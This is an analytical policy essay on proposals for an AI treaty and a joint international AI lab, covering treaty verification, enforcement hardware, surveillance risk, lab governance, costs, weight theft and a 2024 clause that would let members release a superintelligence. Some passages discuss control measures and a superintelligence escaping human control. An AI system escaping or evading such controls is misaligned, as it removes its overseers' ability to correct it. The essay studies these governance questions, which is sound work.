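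Better certificates would not help with this. Rules based on what a model can do would go out of date more slowly, but inspectors would have to test each model, and they could test only the ones they knew about. Cankaya argues that totals of training computation reveal too little, and wants evidence that identifies every run of a model. That would let inspectors check many more kinds of rule, but it would require collecting far more data.

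### Stopping a breach and punishing it

Cankaya's system audits samples after the event, so it can only deter a forbidden training run, not stop one. In his account, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With a 95% chance of detection, the penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain. But a state that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might value the gain above any penalty. It might also finish the training run before the verifier sampled the right records, and by then be too strong to punish.

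This is an argument for equipment that can block a breach automatically. A FlexHEG could stop a chip from running forbidden work. Seevik Controls might do something similar, since a device that holds access keys and approves firmware can also lock out a data centre's owner. But a rival might learn to trigger that lockout using the device in the owner's own building. Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate flaw in a licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict another's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

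It is difficult to choose which parties must approve a punishment. If the accused state is one of them, it will veto its own punishment, and if a majority is enough, its rivals can together shut down its AI industry. The Baruch Plan, which Guerreschi admires, had no veto. Its governing body would have had eleven members, five of them permanent, so under simple majority voting six states could have overruled a superpower. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept such a vote over its data centres now.

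Aarne and Petrie consider nearly the opposite arrangement, in which a group of approvers can change the rules on the chips only by consensus, with a baseline set of rules as a fallback. The parties would then settle most arguments before anyone was accused. Rivals seem more likely to accept this than a vote on each case, but it works only for breaches that a machine can recognise.

Everything else is up to governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Cankaya's paper, has drafted a treaty against superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists sanctions and asset restrictions, and recognises a right to "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" if other methods fail. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040 and deliberately enters "mutually assured compute destruction", a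 term adapted from nuclear deterrence.

The Trustless Computing Association's outline tasks the AI Safety Agency with enforcing a ban but names no penalties. A state expelled from the joint lab would lose dividends, but that threat would matter least to the United States and China, which already have leading labs. Certified evidence could still make punishment more likely, because governments would be more willing to join sanctions if they could check the accusation for themselves.

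### Whether treaty monitoring becomes mass surveillance

Some people who fear superintelligence also fear the policing needed to prevent it. Guerreschi acknowledges that many would "understandably" rather gamble on superintelligence than risk a treaty that becomes an authoritarian dystopia. He claims that the treaty's dynamics and careful design of the negotiations make the treaty "likely or highly likely" to prevent both superintelligence and global authoritarianism.

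A treaty's rules determine how much monitoring it needs. To check a limit on large training runs, inspectors need to know what a few big data centres are doing, but have no reason to read anyone's chatbot conversations. Guerreschi's ban also covers deployment and severe abuse. To check for forbidden uses, inspectors, or AI systems working for them, would have to read at least a sample of people's prompts and the model's answers.

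To protect this material, Cankaya keeps the data inside the prover's building and lets both sides watch everything that comes out of the sealed clusters. The usual result of a check reveals almost nothing. He hopes to replace the clusters eventually with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a prover show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, but these are still slow. In one test on a model with 13 billion parameters, proving a single pass over 2,048 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) took 803 seconds on one accelerator.

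These protections keep one state's secrets from another, which is what rival governments care about most, but they do much less for citizens who fear their own government. In Cankaya's threat model, the prover is a state acting together with its companies, and it must keep the records, or be able to recreate them, for as long as the verifier might ask for them. Such a treaty could therefore require AI companies to keep their users' conversations where the home government could read them. Zero-knowledge proofs would not change that, because the prover needs the data to produce the proof.

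Baker and colleagues would reduce the danger by monitoring only large-scale computing. A treaty could also set short time limits for checks and require companies to delete the records afterward. This would rule out searching old records with better software, one of the advantages Cankaya wants.

Under Guerreschi's plan, citizen-jurors could refuse a government access to the records, a safeguard the other plans lack. But his rules also require lawful access, which would be a serious risk in a system that stored what millions of people had typed. The exceptions that let officials replace jurors would weaken the safeguard further.

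The five functions of Seevik Controls raise a separate worry about power. The Trustless Computing Association wants the same platform to control social media systems as well as AI, and whoever approved the "value systems" of widely used models could influence what people read and hear without watching them. Rivalry between Washington and Beijing might keep either from using the treaty against the other, but it would not keep them from agreeing on powers that both found useful at home. Guerreschi's judgment of "highly likely" therefore depends on limits that the treaty itself would have to contain.

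## Running a joint AI lab that its members can trust

In Guerreschi's original plan, states that accepted a ban on dangerous AI would in return become part-owners of a world-leading lab, the Global Public Benefit AI Lab, with use of its models and a share of its profits. The fullest description of the lab is *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a page that the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, the Trustless Computing Association's treaty project, wrote in spring 2024. At the time, Guerreschi still wanted smaller states to start the treaty process.

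### Who owns it and who votes

Any state or AI firm could join. Member states would manage the consortium, and firms would contribute staff, expertise and part of their intellectual property. In return, they would get a share of the revenue, backed by long-term purchase agreements, and permanent access to the lab's core AI. Firms could also keep selling their own products within safety limits. The first seven states and labs to join would have temporary economic and decision-making advantages over later ones.

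The page does not specify how large the revenue shares would be or whether "access" means using the models on the lab's servers or holding copies of them. A firm with its own copy could keep using it after its government left the treaty.

Guerreschi told the firms that they could not keep their promises of democratic control alone. In *Why should leading AI labs join an open coalition* (2024), he noted that a five-person trust would soon name three of the five members of Anthropic's board, which would leave a few people and their host government in control of potentially world-changing AI. The project reported talks with three of the top five AI labs but named none that had agreed to join. A leading firm would probably have a lot to lose by joining, because it would share its secrets with weaker rivals.

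Most of the money would come through project finance, in which investors expect repayment from the project's earnings. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative would limit their influence through "various mechanisms" but names only non-voting shares. Investors without votes can still refuse to fund the next round, and this lab would need a much larger round every year. The lab would also earn money by issuing compliance certificates, which is a bad idea because it would compete with the firms it certifies.

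The lab would pay staff the market rate and vet them more strictly than the most critical nuclear and biological facilities do. Member states would pass laws against leaking what staff learn. Deciding who does the vetting is harder. If each government cleared its own citizens, it could easily place a spy in the lab. But if every government could reject any candidate, the United States and China might block each other's best researchers.

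A joint lab should at least have people to recruit. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a joint lab for mid-sized AI countries, without the United States and China. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than those two, but that figure includes people who have already moved to American firms.

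The lab's page promises democratic government but gives no formula for votes. The only formula is for the constituent assembly that would write the treaty. The Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024) weights the process by population and economic output. According to the Trustless Computing Association, the weight given to output would gradually fall to zero as members brought literacy and internet access to nearly all their citizens. Citizens would directly elect 20% of the delegates, and a random draw would select another 5%.

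It would be difficult to persuade the US government to accept this formula. The United States has roughly a quarter of the world's output but about 4% of its people, while China has about 17% of each. If every country joined and the two factors counted equally, the United States would start with about 15% of the votes and China with 17%. Once output no longer counted, the American share would fall to about 4% and China's would stay the same. The association offers superpowers extra votes, but only temporarily.

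The assembly could write the same weights into the lab's statute, although the proposal doesn't require this. States that paid for most of the lab would probably object. Abecassis and colleagues suggest following CERN, the European physics laboratory, where members contribute in proportion to their means. A member's access to the models would then depend on how much money, computing, data or talent it supplied. Funders would prefer this, but poorer states would have little of the control that Guerreschi promised them.

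### What $15 billion would buy

In 2024 the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative expected the cost of leading training runs to grow five to ten times a year. It therefore proposed starting with at least $15 billion and increasing the sum at the same rate, unless much more efficient designs appeared. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that growth has been far slower, at about 2.4 times a year for spending on the largest training runs and about 1.9 times for the largest computing clusters. The table applies each rate to the same starting budget.

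| Growth per year | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (2024 forecast, high) | $15 billion | $150 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 5 times (2024 forecast, low) | $15 billion | $75 billion | $375 billion |
| 2.4 times (training runs) | $15 billion | $36 billion | $86 billion |
| 1.9 times (clusters) | $15 billion | $29 billion | $54 billion |

Even the low forecast for year three exceeds the roughly $300 billion that American companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. The high forecast exceeds the $1.4 trillion combined annual output of the four African and South American states the project had consulted.

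The 2024 page also described ten-billion-dollar training runs as likely in 2025. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the leading run that year, for xAI's Grok 4, cost about $480 million, roughly a twentieth as much. They project that in 2028 a leading run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. They warn that the underlying data are weak, and cite one forecaster who expects clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by then and another who expects $10 billion to $100 billion. Their figures cover single runs and clusters, but a lab also pays for many experiments, salaries and failed attempts every year.

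By their projections, a leading cluster would cost $10.8 billion in 2027, so $15 billion would pay for one that year but not in 2028. That sum is plausible as initial funding but would be a poor long-term budget. Guerreschi's figures have varied. In June 2024, the Trustless Computing Association put the cost of the whole treaty organisation, including the lab, at $15 billion or more "in the long term". Within about a year, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI was aiming for a lab "funded at several hundred billion dollars". Neither document includes a budget that explains the difference.

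### What members could check

Members would also need to know what the lab's machines were doing. Under the first security rule, which applies the Paradigms' approach, the lab would publish nearly all its critical software and hardware designs, and outside experts would review them intensively. They could find a hidden weakness in the programs that load a model or control who can use it. They would learn much less about the model itself, because its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, which experts cannot read as they would read source code.

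The second rule would give users proof that the servers were running the published code. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative points out that no open-source licence requires this, not even the GNU Affero licence, which is written for server software. The page does not specify a method, but remote attestation is the obvious one. The user's device would compare the server's signed hash of the running program with the hash of the compiled public code.

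If the hashes match, the operator has not swapped the program, provided that the chip reports the hash correctly and that compiling the code always produces the same file. The lab could do the same for the weights by publishing their hash, which would not reveal the weights. Members would then know that no partner had quietly substituted a version of the model that favoured its own side. This would be very useful for a lab shared by rivals, but it would not show that the model was safe, because a dangerous model would also match its published hash.

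Someone therefore has to examine the model. Under the third rule, the lab would keep dangerous weights secret, and expert delegates from member states and independent researchers would inspect the secret parts on everyone else's behalf, much as a parliamentary committee reviews classified intelligence. The page calls this a "translucent oversight process". Outsiders would again have to trust people whose work they cannot check, a need that trustless computing was supposed to remove. The safeguards are meant to be stronger than those of national committees, but the page does not specify how many delegates there would be, who would choose them or what they could do if they found something alarming.

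*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers more practical detail, though for a single project under the US government. A board of technical experts would have legal power to stop the project from training a new model. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and an employee with a safety concern could have a surrogate argue the case anonymously. Guerreschi's delegates would need similar powers, since a committee that can only read and report might see a disaster coming and be unable to stop it.

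The delegates would also need somewhere to test the models. If each took a copy home, every delegate's office would become a target for thieves. Testing on the lab's own computers would mean relying on the institution they were supposed to check. Cankaya's sealed clusters, each trusted by a different party, would suit this testing well.

### Theft and concentrated power

Since 2025 several studies have examined joint labs, often under the label "CERN for AI", which covers very different projects. For example, *Building CERN for AI*, by the think tank CFG, describes a European research body modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency. Guerreschi's lab is more ambitious because it would aim to lead the world and would belong to the same organisation that bans dangerous work elsewhere.

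A lab that held the world's best model would be a target for the most skilled spies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without a government's help, developers may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. In a joint lab, the governments best able to provide that help would also be the most likely to steal the weights.

Spreading the lab over several countries would not solve this. Abecassis and colleagues recommend a few core sites, with some of the computing elsewhere. If three sites each held a full copy of the weights, and a thief had an independent 10% chance of breaking into each, the chance of theft would be about 27%, up from 10% with one site. Secret sharing could protect weights in storage, but a site running the model at a useful speed needs all the weights in its chips' memory. Extra sites do protect members against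 a host government that seizes or shuts one down. Guerreschi calls his lab "partly decentralised" without saying which parts he would spread out.

Another option is to make theft between members pointless. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one and giving both governments the resulting model. Each government would adapt the model to its own values, and the two would split the computing power to run it roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib call leaks between the two sides a "feature", because they would keep either side from gaining a decisive lead. The scheme works only while the joint lab stays ahead of any secret national project, so it would still need much of the monitoring that an AI treaty would. It also offers little to the rest of the world, which would face two superpowers with the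 same overwhelming technology.

Guerreschi addresses the risk of concentrated power more fully than the risk of theft. In the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, he accepts that the organisation might become a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order, and might keep exclusive control over one or a few of the most capable systems. He would restrain it with checks and balances, periodic conventions to revise the rules, and a federal constitution that left as much as possible to states and citizens.

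These are sensible limits for a government, but they may be too slow for an AI lab. Whoever controlled a model that gave them a decisive military advantage could act long before the next convention. All three agencies would also belong to one organisation, so a faction that captured its leadership would control the best model, the safety rules and the certificates. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would get its authority from Congress, which is outside the project, and Guerreschi's lab would need a comparable outside body.

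The 2026 essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* questions whether a joint lab would help. It argues that without a pause elsewhere, a new public lab would stay two or three generations behind and do little for safety. It says a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies would help, but the companies would never agree to it. The essay recommends binding red lines first, then an inspection agency. Guerreschi's design pairs its lab with a ban, so the first criticism doesn't apply to it. The second is harder to answer, because he needs the leading firms to join and has announced no agreement with any of them.

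### The choice to release a superintelligence

A short passage near the end of the lab's 2024 page describes the most serious decision the organisation could take. If safety research advanced far enough, or if someone else seemed about to release a more dangerous system, members might decide "after wide participation and pondering" to relax their rules against losing control of AI, or even to "intentionally unleash a Superintelligence".

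In a June 2024 article, the Trustless Computing Association said the lab would have a "sizeable" research programme on safe superintelligence, because it might have to build or release one before a competitor did. The association called the likelihood of keeping such a system under human control "exceedingly low", but hoped that an uncontrolled superintelligence might still want to protect humanity.

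The 2024 texts set no voting threshold for this decision. Guerreschi blames vetoes for the failure of the Baruch Plan, and for most decisions a majority can correct its mistakes later. But a veto makes most sense for this decision, because nobody could recall a superintelligence that had escaped control. The research programme would also undermine the ban. Other states would see the organisation's own lab doing work that they were forbidden to do, and might reasonably conclude that they should continue in secret.

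By early 2026 Guerreschi had reversed his emphasis. He wrote that a treaty would be a good outcome only if it "reliably prevents ASI and grave misuse" and reduced the concentration of power and wealth. He still sympathised with people who feared a treaty would permanently block AI's benefits, so he may want to allow a later exception. But a treaty cannot reliably prevent superintelligence if it lets a majority release one because a rival is getting close.

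A change of strategy could explain this. A coalition of small states had a competitive reason to prepare its own superintelligence while the United States and China raced outside it. A treaty that bound both superpowers would remove most of that reason. Guerreschi's 2026 appeals do not mention the earlier clause or give this or any other explanation.

Those appeals do not mention the lab either. The funding proposal from around the start of 2025 still included it as one of the plan's three parts. That was before what the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI calls its "strategic pivot" from states to people with influence on Trump. Guerreschi has not announced dropping the lab. It was mainly meant to attract countries without advanced AI, and the two countries he is now courting already have advanced AI. But he still insists that a treaty reduce the concentration of wealth and power, and he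 had proposed to share both through the lab.
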